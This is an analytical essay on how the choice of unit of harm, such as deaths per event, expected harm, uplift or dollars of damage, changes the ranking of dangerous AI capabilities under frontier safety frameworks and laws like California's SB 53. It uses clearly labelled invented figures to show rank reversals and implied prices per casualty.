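# Choosing the unit of harm when setting dangerous-capability thresholds

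## What a capability threshold is and where the unit of harm enters

A dangerous-capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer must add safeguards to a model or hold it back. Companies set out these thresholds and the required responses in published policies called frontier safety frameworks. The first framework appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul the following May, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and by December 2025 twelve developers had published frameworks. Nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. California, New York and the European Union now have rules that build on the same idea.

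Every capability threshold depends on a view of which harms are bad enough to guard against. Setting the threshold therefore requires a unit of harm, which is the quantity used to express danger, such as deaths in a single event or the number of people affected. The choice of unit can determine which capability a developer guards most heavily. Help with making a pathogen easily outranks help with defrauding bank customers if the unit is deaths per event, but the fraud may rank first if the unit is people affected per year. A change in ranking that results only from a change of unit is a rank reversal.

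### What a threshold does

A developer names an ability, tests its models for it, and adds safeguards when a model has or may have it. Typical safeguards are filters that block dangerous requests and security to prevent theft of the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main policy on severe risks, sets two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, while one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

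OpenAI first used the Critical level in practice in the summer of 2026, when it tested an upcoming model, Astra, and could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. It expanded its testing and slowed work on the model until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

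In this case, OpenAI acted in August on a "cannot rule out" judgment, weeks before it reached a firm finding, so a threshold can trigger action on uncertain evidence. The description of the ability specifies what the model can do to a computer system but doesn't mention deaths, dollars or victims, so readers have to infer why the ability is worrying.

### Compute, capability and risk

Developers and regulators use three main kinds of threshold, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes by what each measures.

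A compute threshold is an amount of computation spent on training. The EU's AI Act, for example, classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) as posing systemic risk. Anyone with the training records can check the number, and a developer can forecast it before training starts. But it is a poor guide to danger, because better algorithms let developers build risky systems with less computation, and some large models have only harmless abilities. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, therefore recommends compute only as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely.

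A capability threshold, such as the one Astra reached, is a level of ability, while a risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. Older industries have many risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, Koessler and colleagues sketch a risk threshold with economic damage as its explicit unit of harm: the chance that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

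The labels can mislead. In 2023 OpenAI called its thresholds "risk thresholds", although they described abilities and gave no probability or severity of harm.

People ultimately care about risk, but developers write thresholds about ability because it is easier to measure. To estimate the risk from a model, a company has to know how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are, whether they can get access, and how well their targets can defend themselves. Governments hold much of that information, and companies hold the rest, on what their models can do and how customers use them. There are also few past incidents to learn from, and a company whose release date depends on a risk estimate has a motive to produce a low one. To measure ability, a developer can give a model a set of problems and count how many it solves. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*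 (2025) adds the requirement that several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on a model, which is hard for risk estimates to meet at present.

With risk thresholds, a company can state the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and hold both to the same level. Capability thresholds alone provide no common scale, and Koessler and colleagues warn that a company relying on them may set them at quite different levels of risk in different fields without noticing. They also observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and seldom asked how likely that was. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds.

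Meta takes a hybrid approach. It starts with outcomes it regards as intolerable and asks whether a model would uniquely enable someone to bring them about. This makes the harm more explicit, but Meta still has to judge how much a particular model helps.

### From the harm to the test

Google sets its thresholds by identifying the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then defining each threshold as the minimal set of abilities a model needs for one of those paths. Most frameworks follow some form of this method. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons shows where the unit of harm enters the definition. The version below comes from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, in which the company explains how it meets its legal duties.

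1. *The harm.* OpenAI wants to prevent severe harm, which includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Both units are explicit.
2. *The scenario.* A person with basic technical training, who could not make a biological weapon alone, makes a known one with a model's help and releases it.
3. *The ability.* The model can give such a person meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could offer. The deaths have gone. What remains is the help, and the kind of person who receives it.
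4. *The test.* Developers compare a model's long answers to biology questions with those of experts, run trials with novices, or use question sets such as LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of laboratory knowledge. What comes out is a score or a rating of helpfulness.

A reader who saw only the score could not infer the 50 deaths behind it. The sentence at the third step does not determine the definition of harm either, because the same description of an ability can serve two definitions. OpenAI uses nearly the same sentence for the High level in its Preparedness Framework, while noting that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

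That need not be a mistake. Help that lets a novice make a weapon able to kill 60 people might also let the novice make one able to kill thousands, in which case one description would cover both. But this is a claim about weapons and attackers, so it belongs to the second step, and no test of the model's biology skills can confirm it.

The tests are indirect too. OpenAI describes them as proxies: some results can help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but no single result establishes that it has. The final decision is a judgment on all the evidence, including expert opinion, and OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The unit of harm can therefore re-enter at this last stage through the decision-makers' discretion, which outsiders have a hard time checking.

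### Unit, cut-off and combining rule

The phrase "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident" combines three decisions that people often argue about as if they were one.

The units are deaths per incident and dollars per incident. Ten attacks in one year that kill ten people each therefore count as ten deaths per incident, even though they kill 100 people that year.

The cut-off is the value at which the threshold is reached, here 50 and $1 billion. People who agree on a unit can still disagree widely about the cut-off. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept runs from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country, according to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite. Moving the cut-off changes how many events count as severe but not their order on the scale, whereas changing the unit can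 change which of two events is worse.

The word "or" joins the two cut-offs, 50 deaths and $1 billion of damage. An attack that kills 40 people and does $900 million of damage falls short because it meets neither. A rule that added the two fractions, 40/50 and 900/1,000, would give 1.7, well above a threshold of 1. If "and" joined the cut-offs, an attack that killed 10,000 people but did little damage to property would not count, which is presumably a result nobody wants.

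The same kind of decision also comes up when hazards share a unit. US rules for rocket launches once limited the risks from debris, toxic release and blast to 30 in a million each. The regulator later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for the three together. The total allowed risk rose only slightly, from 90 to 100 in a million, but a launch with a debris risk of 50 in a million and no other hazard would fail the old rule and pass the new one.

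### The candidate units

The main candidates, with the terms that go with them, are these:

- Severity per event is the size of the harm if the event happens, usually in deaths or dollars from one incident.
- Expected harm is severity multiplied by probability or yearly frequency, summed over the possible events, so that small and frequent harms add up.
- Uplift is how much a model raises an actor's chance of causing harm over a baseline, meaning the tools the actor is assumed to have without it. If the chance goes from 1% to 3%, the relative uplift is threefold and the absolute uplift is two percentage points.
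- The number of people affected takes in everyone who suffers the harm, including those who lose savings or private data and survive.
- Reversibility is the extent to which victims or society can undo the harm afterwards.
- Speed, or onset time, is the time between the start of an attack or failure and the harm, and so the time that defenders have to act.
- Breadth of access is how many people, of what skill and resources, can use a capability to cause harm.

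Uplift and breadth of access measure steps on the way to harm rather than harm in the everyday sense. This is probably why they remain in the wording of thresholds when deaths are left out. A developer can test whether a novice does better with a model than without it, but not how many people would die.

### The frameworks and laws

OpenAI has two frameworks. The second version of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve themselves. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting this document because it no longer fitted the company's systems. No finished replacement appears to be public as of early December. OpenAI added the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet Californian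 and European requirements. It sorts models into three tiers of ability for cyber offence, for loss of control, and for CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), and treats harmful manipulation as a fourth category that is still exploratory.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework dates from May 2024, and the latest version Google DeepMind lists is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.0 grouped them under misuse, machine-learning research, and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

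Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and is the latest version on the company's policy page, which was last updated on 2 December. For each threshold, the policy sets out what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also promises a public Risk Report every three to six months. The policy does not define "catastrophic risk" with a number. It uses the words in their plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Since version 3.0, of February 2026, the policy has also formally included marginal risk, the risk one model adds to a world in which other developers' models already exist.

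California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that describes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Unlike Anthropic, the law defines "catastrophic risk" with specific figures.

New York's RAISE Act is a second state law on frontier models. OpenAI's June 2026 policy proposal, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, groups it with SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 and says Congress should adopt the laws' common requirements nationally. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes AI companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for the Californian, New York and European rules.

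The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. For each systemic risk, signatories must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must define these tiers in terms of capabilities and may add estimates of risk.

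## How the choice of unit changes which capability ranks first

In American coal mining, deaths per ton of coal fell between 1950 and 1970, while deaths per miner rose. Crouch and Wilson described the two trends in *Risk/Benefit Analysis* (1982), and Slovic retells the case in *The Risk Game* (1997) to show how the choice of measure can make a technology look more or less risky.

*Risk Assessment and Occupational Health* (Laird) reports, from official statistics, that accidents killed 1.15 people per million tons of coal in 1950 and 0.42 in 1970, a fall of 63%. Over the same period, deaths per thousand miners rose from 1.33 to 1.81, or by 36%. Slovic calls this increase marginal, which seems to understate it. The two measures moved in opposite directions because machinery let each miner dig about four times as much coal. Output grew from 516 to 603 million tons while the daily workforce shrank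 from 483,000 to 144,000. Deaths per miner equal deaths per ton multiplied by tons per miner, so the fourfold rise in tons per miner more than cancelled the fall in deaths per ton.

Multiplying the rates back out gives a third measure, total deaths, which also improved, falling from roughly 600 a year to about 260. The drop came entirely from having fewer miners, since the risk to each one went up.

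More accident data would not show which figure to use. Crouch and Wilson thought deaths per ton suited a nation that needs a certain amount of coal, and deaths per worker suited a labour leader. They wanted analysts to present both and let the decision-maker choose. Laird objects that this treats the total as the public interest and the miners' risk as special pleading. He also points out that the method doesn't ensure that an analyst will think of every relevant measure. Slovic lists nine ways to express the risk of death alone, including deaths per facility, deaths per million dollars of product and lost life expectancy.

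The denominator still matters in current work. Economists estimate the "value of a statistical life" from the extra pay that workers receive for riskier jobs. Scotton's *New risk rates, inter-industry differentials and the magnitude of VSL estimates* found that the result ranged from $8 million to $18 million depending on choices in the risk measure, including the denominator and whether to count the self-employed.

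### The choices inside a definition of risk

Comparisons between energy sources raise the same problem, with more units to choose from. For instance, the ranking of six competing energy technologies by risk depends on how the analyst defines risk. Fischhoff's *Risk* (1989), a guide written for a committee of the US National Research Council, breaks such a definition into several choices, any of which can change the ranking.

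An analyst has to decide which kinds of harm to include, such as deaths, illnesses and environmental damage. Fischhoff observes that counting only one kind favours technologies that cause several. For example, if one power plant causes ten deaths a year and no other harm, while another causes eight deaths, 500 illnesses and a poisoned river, the second looks safer when only deaths are counted.

The choice of summary figure can also change the ranking. Analysts have used yearly deaths, deaths per hour of exposure, lost life expectancy and lost working days. Lost life expectancy gives more weight to a death at 20 than to one at 70, while a plain count weighs them equally. A yearly average can be the same for a technology that kills a few people every year and one that is harmless until a rare disaster.

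Some of the worst disputes are about which deaths to count against an energy source. One question is whether a power station's total should include deaths from mining and transporting its fuel. Another arises because a wind farm needs a second source of electricity when the wind drops, and counting that source's deaths against wind power may change the ranking. According to Fischhoff, much of the acrimony in the energy debates was about how to treat the risks of back-up sources.

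A related decision is how broadly to define each category, because hazards that seem negligible separately can add up to a large one when grouped. In Fischhoff's example, people may worry about lead in the environment as a whole while ignoring the lead solder in tuna cans.

Slovic calls defining risk "an exercise in power", because whoever defines risk largely determines which option comes out best. An AI developer that writes its own framework has this power over its thresholds.

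### Where each unit enters expected harm

Most of the candidate units for AI thresholds are connected, because they are parts of one calculation. The harm that a model adds in an average year is:

extra expected harm = number of actors × change in the yearly chance that each attempts and succeeds × severity

Actors differ, so a careful analyst does this separately for each group, such as novices and trained biologists, and adds the results.

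If 1,000 people would like to carry out some attack and each has a 1% chance of trying in a given year, there will be an average of ten attempts a year. If a model raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 1% to 3%, successful attacks rise from 0.1 to 0.3 a year. At 50 deaths per successful attack, the additional 0.2 attacks add ten expected deaths a year.

Uplift affects the probability in this calculation. Absolute uplift can be multiplied directly by the amount of harm, but relative uplift must first be combined with the starting probability, since tripling a one-in-a-million chance adds only two in a million.

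Breadth of access also affects probability, because it determines the number of actors. If ten times as many people gain the ability, the model adds two attacks a year instead of 0.2, even though it helps each person no more than before.

The chance that someone attempts an attack is easy to overlook. A trial that gives volunteers a task, with and without a model, measures only how often attempts succeed. If the model also encourages people to try, so that 2% do so each year instead of 1%, the model in the example adds 0.5 attacks a year rather than 0.2, and the trial would not detect the difference.

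Severity is the number of people affected multiplied by the average harm to each. The number affected is separate from probability, because two equally probable risks can threaten very different numbers of people. *The low‐carbon risk society*, a paper on trade-offs between risks in energy and climate policy, draws on a checklist by Graham and Wiener that treats probability and the size of the exposed population separately.

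Speed and reversibility affect severity. A fast attack gives defenders less time to limit how many people it reaches, and an irreversible harm lasts longer for each victim.

A model may make attacks worse as well as more frequent. The analyst must then calculate expected harm with the model and subtract expected harm without it. If each attack in the example killed 80 people with the model's help and 50 without it, expected deaths would be 24 a year with the model and five without, so the model would add 19 a year rather than ten.

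### Four capabilities ranked nine ways

The figures below are invented to show how a ranking can change, and they don't describe any real model. Capability A is help for novices with a known biological weapon, B is help for experts with a novel pathogen, C is automated cyberattack, and D is mass manipulation.

| Invented figures | A: known weapon | B: novel pathogen | C: cyberattack | D: manipulation |
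|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events a year without the model | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 20 | 4 |
| Events a year with the model | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 30 | 5 |
| Deaths per event | 2,000 | 5 million | 1 | 20 |
| People affected per event | 10,000 | 500 million | 1 million | 20 million |
| Damage per event | $20 billion | $10 trillion | $500 million | $100 million |
| People newly able to do it | 20,000 | 500 | 100,000 | 50 |

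Harm per event stays the same with and without the model, to keep the arithmetic simple. The number of extra events is the difference between the first two rows, and multiplying it by the harm per event gives the yearly totals. Relative uplift is the number of events with the model divided by the number without it, which makes it an average over everyone who might attempt the attack.

| Unit of harm | A | B | C | D | Order, worst first |
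|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative uplift | 5 times | 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.25 times | A, B, C, D |
| Extra events a year | 0.008 | 0.0002 | 10 | 1 | C, D, A, B |
| Deaths per event | 2,000 | 5 million | 1 | 20 | B, A, D, C |
| Extra expected deaths a year | 16 | 1,000 | 10 | 20 | B, D, A, C |
| People affected per event | 10,000 | 500 million | 1 million | 20 million | B, D, C, A |
| Extra people affected a year | 80 | 100,000 | 10 million | 20 million | D, C, B, A |
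| Damage per event | $20 billion | $10 trillion | $500 million | $100 million | B, A, C, D |
| Extra expected damage a year | $160 million | $2 billion | $5 billion | $100 million | C, B, A, D |
| People newly able to do it | 20,000 | 500 | 100,000 | 50 | C, A, B, D |

Ranking the capabilities by each of the nine units gives nine different orders. Every capability ranks first on at least one unit and last on at least one other. The ranking by relative uplift is the exact reverse of the ranking by extra people affected.

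Capability A ranks first on relative uplift because its baseline is very low. The model increases the expected rate fivefold, from one attack every 500 years to one every 100 years. C's relative uplift is only 50%, but its baseline is 20 attacks a year, so the model adds ten attacks every year.

Suppose that, for both capability A and capability B, the people newly able to cause the harm are responsible for all the extra events. Each of these people then has the same added chance of causing an event in a given year, about one in 2.5 million, under either capability. A gives 40 times as many people this ability, but a B event kills 2,500 times as many victims, so B adds 62.5 times as many expected deaths.

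D leads on people affected for a different reason. Each campaign reaches 20 million people and kills one in a million of them, whereas A kills one in five of the people it affects. A developer that counts everyone affected equally will rank D first, while one that counts only deaths will rank it far below B and, on the yearly figures, slightly above A.

Counting only extra deaths is also a choice, and it changes the ranking. With the model available, C causes more deaths in total than A, 30 a year compared with 20. But most of C's deaths would have happened without the model, which adds only 10 a year to C and 16 to A, so A is worse when only extra deaths count.

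### Per event or per year

B causes the most damage and affects the most people per event. Per year, C causes more damage than B, and D affects more people than B. Choosing between "per event" and "per year" is therefore part of choosing the unit.

Switching from harm per event to harm per year reverses the order of two capabilities when the one with less severe events has more of them, by a factor larger than the gap in severity. A B event does 20,000 times as much damage as a C event, but the model adds 50,000 times as many C events as B events, so C ranks above B in damage per year. A B event causes five million times as many deaths as a C event, which the 50,000-fold gap in frequency can't offset, so B still ranks above C in deaths per year.

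A yearly figure has the advantage that it doesn't depend on where one event ends and the next begins. If one piece of malware hits 1,000 companies, an analyst could record one event or 1,000. The damage per event would differ by a factor of 1,000, but the damage per year would be the same.

Yearly figures depend on how widely the developer draws the category, which is Fischhoff's point about lead. C adds $5 billion of expected damage a year and B adds $2 billion. If the developer splits C into three equal capabilities, such as fraud, extortion and sabotage, each adds about $1.7 billion and B ranks first, even though the attacks are the same. Splitting "cyber" into narrower thresholds can therefore make each one look less urgent, even when the developer does it only to make its tests more precise.

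### When no reversal can occur

If one capability is at least as bad as another on every unit, it never ranks below the other, whichever of those units a developer chooses. The same is true when the units are added together, as long as each has a positive weight. Economists apply the same test to policies when they look for one that leaves nobody worse off, and Fischhoff's checklist puts this search for "dominating alternatives" first among the ways to add up benefits across people.

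Among A, B, C and D, no capability is higher than another on all nine units. A fifth invented capability, E, is lower than A on all nine. E is help for novices with a chemical weapon, and the model raises the frequency of such events from 0.001 to 0.004 a year. Each event kills 200 people, affects 2,000 and does $1 billion of damage, and 5,000 people become newly able to cause one. People could still disagree about whether E deserves a threshold, but none of the nine units would justify guarding it more heavily than A.

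This guarantee holds only for the units on the list. Some chemical agents act within minutes, while an infection usually takes days to cause symptoms, so E could rank above A in a table that included onset time.

Regulators often rely on an assumption weaker than dominance. According to the National Academies' *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process*, analysts usually study a few serious outcomes, such as cancer or the loss of a species, and assume that protecting against those will protect against the rest. This is reasonable if the harms rise and fall together, but it becomes doubtful as the list of harms grows to include psychological, social and economic effects.

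A 1987 accident in Brazil shows how widely the measures of harm can differ. Two men looking for scrap metal opened a capsule of radioactive caesium. Four people died and 50 needed medical treatment for contamination, so by deaths the accident was comparable to a bad car crash. But the clean-up cost $20 million, and the wholesale value of the whole state's farm produce fell by half. Sales of manufactured goods also fell, although the National Academies note that those goods could not plausibly have been contaminated.

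In the invented table, the units agree within biology, where B is worse than A on deaths, people affected and damage per event. They no longer agree once the comparison includes cyberattack and manipulation. A single unit might therefore be good enough for ranking threats within one field but still mislead a company deciding how to divide its effort between fields.

### Whether expected harm is the only true unit

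A risk analyst might object that this exercise confuses danger with the factors used to calculate it. On this view, danger is expected harm, and uplift, access and deaths per event are proxies for it. A developer that ranks capabilities by one of these proxies hasn't finished the calculation.

Much of this is right. The number of people who gain an ability matters only if some of them could do damage with it, and a fivefold uplift matters only because of the attacks that might follow. Comparing each proxy with expected harm also shows what the proxy leaves out. Ranking by deaths per event gives the same order as ranking by expected deaths if the model adds the same number of events of each kind, but in the table that number ranges from 0.0002 to 10. Ranking by relative uplift also gives that order if every capability has the same expected harm without the model, but in the table that baseline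 is 4, 1,000, 20 and 80 expected deaths a year for A, B, C and D.

But expected harm has to be measured in some unit. The three yearly totals in the table are all expected harms, but B ranks first on deaths, C on damage and D on people affected. To combine them into a single number, someone has to decide how many dollars or manipulated voters count for as much as one death, and calculating probabilities can't settle that.

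It is also an average, which differs greatly from the most likely outcome. Over a decade with the model available, there is about a 99.6% chance that no B event occurs. The most likely result is therefore that B adds no deaths, while C adds around 100 and D around 200. B leads by a wide margin when capabilities are ranked by the average, but ties with A for last place when they are ranked by the most likely outcome. Fischhoff suggests that in such cases analysts might look at how widely the harm varies over time, as well as its mean. Lathrop (1981), in *Evaluating Technological Risk*, lists the possibility of catastrophe as a separate factor, alongside equity and the degree of control.

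In practice, the probabilities are often unknown. Suppose one expert thinks the model adds a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a B event, and another thinks it adds one in a thousand. B then adds between five and 5,000 expected deaths a year, a range that moves it from last of the four to first. The ranking by damage is even more sensitive to error, because B would tie with C if its added frequency were only two and a half times the figure in the table. No company could detect an error of that size by watching for events that happen once in thousands of years.

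Laird warns that when data are thin, insisting on expected values puts the burden of proof on those who think a hazard deserves attention, because the hazard does not count until somebody has evidence of harm. For AI, this bias would tend to favour action on C, which has a record of past attacks, over action on B, which has none. An analyst who enters zero for B because it has never happened is making a very strong assumption. When someone claims there is no evidence of a risk, Laird recommends asking whether there is any evidence of safety.

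A developer has to decide what to guard while the probabilities are still uncertain, so it relies on what it can measure or imagine. If it has run an uplift trial and little else, A will look worst. B will look worst if it asks only how bad an event could be, which Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly did in 2024. Either way, the developer is ranking capabilities by a proxy and in effect treating the missing factors as equal across them, without defending that choice. Publishing even a very wide range for each missing factor would let outsiders check whether the ranking holds across those ranges.

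## Deaths and dollars in a single event

Developers and lawmakers state severity per event more openly than any other unit of harm, naming a number of casualties or a sum of money that one incident must exceed. The numbers vary widely, even within one company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework reserves the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Its Frontier Governance Framework sets a far lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion.

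The lower figures follow California's SB 53, whose text AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Intangible property counts toward the $1 billion, but a fall in the value of shares does not.

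OpenAI's version of the law's cut-off counts only deaths. A chlorine release that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would exceed California's cut-off but not OpenAI's. The difference may matter little in practice, since OpenAI presents the 50 deaths as one example of severe harm rather than its full definition.

### Two cut-offs at one company

If "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, the Preparedness Framework's cut-off is 40 times the other document's for casualties and 200 times for money. An attack that killed 500 people or did $50 billion of damage would count as severe harm under the other document but not under the Preparedness Framework.

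OpenAI says the high bar lets it give the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms. This is reasonable, because a safety team has limited time and a bar of 50 deaths would put a gas attack on a train in the same class as a pandemic. The bar also helps OpenAI decide which fields to track most closely, since a field qualifies only if someone can describe a plausible route to severe harm. Similarly, OpenAI gives priority to biology tests because biological weapons could do more harm than chemical ones, and it uses the results as indicators for chemical weapons too.

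SB 53 sets the lower severity threshold, and it is legally enforceable. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking the framework it publishes under the law. OpenAI describes its voluntary Preparedness Framework as covering cases where its own practices go beyond legal requirements. The framework does go further in how OpenAI responds, since a model reaching the Critical level can lead the company to halt development. But its severity threshold is higher, so it covers fewer harms than SB 53.

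The Frontier Governance Framework's upper tiers for biological weapons and cyber closely match the High and Critical levels of the Preparedness Framework, even though the two documents' money cut-offs differ 200-fold. OpenAI therefore seems to have given the numbers little weight when it drew these thresholds. Although its descriptions of dangerous abilities don't follow this pattern, two bars could work well as two tiers, with reporting and safeguards at the lower one and a halt at the higher one.

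### Definitions without numbers

Anthropic puts no number on "catastrophic" and deals with SB 53's figures in separate compliance documents. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons comes closest to a number, covering weapons whose consequences could be comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. The pandemic killed millions of people, so this threshold is far higher than OpenAI's. For known weapons, Anthropic refers only to "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

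A reference event such as COVID-19 has some advantages over a number. Readers remember it, and it covers deaths, illness, closed schools and lost output together, so Anthropic doesn't have to convert one into another. It is less useful for harms unlike a pandemic. An attack on power grids might cost as much as COVID-19 but kill a thousandth as many people, and readers could reasonably disagree about whether its consequences are comparable.

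Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) puts no number on "severe" and doesn't define it in the glossary that Google added in April. Yet the word separates two kinds of threshold. Models at a Critical Capability Level may pose a risk of severe harm, while those at the new Tracked Capability Levels may pose a risk of "significant but not severe" harm. Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, at the higher level and only a less formal assessment at the lower one. It uses nearly the same phrase, additional expected harm "at severe scale", for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, so outsiders can't tell whether a severe cyberattack has to be as bad as a severe biological attack.

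Even a rough number would tell outsiders whether Google has in mind tens of deaths or millions. A developer could fairly object that nobody can predict whether a model will contribute to 49 deaths or 51, and that a number may exclude a harm nobody foresaw. But Google could publish a rough number and keep its discretion over borderline cases.

### The implied price of a casualty

When a definition sets one threshold for casualties and another for financial damage, dividing the damage threshold by the casualty threshold gives an implied price per casualty. For SB 53, this is $1 billion divided by 50, or $20 million.

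The implied price per casualty was lower in earlier drafts of SB 53. A California Assembly bill analysis describes a version with thresholds of more than 100 people and the same $1 billion, which implies $10 million per casualty. Lawmakers later halved the number of people but kept the dollar threshold, which doubled the implied price. New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) applied to harms that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or did at least $1 billion of damage. The governor signed an amended version in December, and its definition is identical to California's, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*.

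| Definition | People | Money | Implied price per casualty |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act as signed | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 killed | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
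| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million |
| Anthropic's policy, novel weapons only | Comparable to COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 | None |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | No figure | No figure | None |

The figure of $100 million per person takes the low end of both of OpenAI's phrases, "thousands" of people and "hundreds of billions" of dollars. Reading them as 9,000 people and $200 billion gives about $22 million per person, while 2,000 people and $900 billion gives $450 million.

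These prices can be compared with the value of a statistical life, which US agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Scotton's estimates of that value ran from $8 million to $18 million. The $10 million in New York's first version falls inside that range, and California's $20 million is just above it. OpenAI's $100 million is roughly six to twelve times as high as the estimates. The true gaps are probably wider, because the value of a statistical life covers only deaths, while SB 53 and the Preparedness Framework count some injuries as equal to a death.

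The more money a threshold equates with one casualty, the less weight it gives to financial harm. Suppose a cyberattack on a payment system costs $10 billion and kills nobody, while a toxic release kills 300 people and does little damage to property. The cyberattack ranks as worse under California's SB 53, because it reaches ten times the money cut-off while the release reaches six times the casualty cut-off. The release ranks as worse under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because it reaches 15% of the casualty cut-off while the cyberattack reaches 5% of the money cut-off. The rankings differ because $10 billion is equivalent to 500 casualties under SB 53 but only 100 under the Preparedness Framework.

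The table below shows how the price affects yearly totals for the invented capabilities from the previous section. Each total is the capability's extra expected damage divided by the price, plus its extra expected deaths.

| Price per death | A: known weapon | B: novel pathogen | C: cyberattack | D: manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 32 | 1,200 | 510 | 30 |
| $20 million | 24 | 1,100 | 260 | 25 |
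| $100 million | 18 | 1,020 | 60 | 21 |

From the lowest price to the highest, C's total falls by 88% and B's by 15%, but C ranks second in every row. C would overtake B only at a price below about $3 million and would fall behind D only above about $490 million. For a company that needs only the ranking, the choice among these three prices affects only A and D, which swap places at $15 million. The choice matters much more to a company that divides its safety budget in proportion to harm, because C would get more than a quarter of the budget at $10 million and about a twentieth at $100 million.

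### Whether lawmakers set an exchange rate

A legislator might object that nobody in Sacramento meant to price a life at $20 million. The bill sets separate cut-offs for casualties and damage, and the word "or" means that meeting either one makes an incident a catastrophe. The bill's history supports this objection, because lawmakers halved the number of casualties but left the dollar amount the same. If they had been thinking about an exchange rate, they would probably have changed the amount too, or explained why they didn't.

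The objection is right about intentions and about incidents above the cut-offs. SB 53 classes both an incident that costs $10 billion and one that kills 300 people as catastrophic, without ranking them. It would be wrong to infer that California would accept one more death to save $21 million.

But whatever the drafters intended, the cut-offs decide which incidents trigger legal duties. An incident that seriously injures 51 people can trigger the same duties as one that destroys just over $1 billion of property, so the law treats the two harms as equal at that boundary. An incident that destroys $900 million of property and injures nobody triggers no duties under this definition. When California halved the number of people required, it widened the definition to cover more physical attacks but no more financial ones.

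Developers need the comparison more than legislators do. A company that uses a severity cut-off to choose which fields to track, as OpenAI does, is deciding which threats get its staff and computing power. If its money cut-off is far too high relative to its casualty cut-off, cyber and financial threats will be less likely to qualify, even if nobody at the company believes a life is worth $100 million.

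A developer may have good reasons to set a dollar threshold that is high relative to its death threshold. Insurance and public funds can replace lost money, and large losses happen in ordinary commerce, so a low dollar threshold would catch many events that nobody considers catastrophic. The developer could state its reasons next to its figures.

Inflation will also lower the implied price in California, because SB 53 doesn't adjust its $1 billion threshold. At 3% inflation, $1 billion would be worth about $740 million in today's money after ten years, and the implied price would have fallen from $20 million to about $15 million. From January 2027, a state department must review several of the law's definitions every year, including that of a frontier model, but "catastrophic risk" is not one of them.

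### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. That is over six times SB 53's cut-off but only about 3% of $200 billion, the low end of OpenAI's "hundreds of billions".

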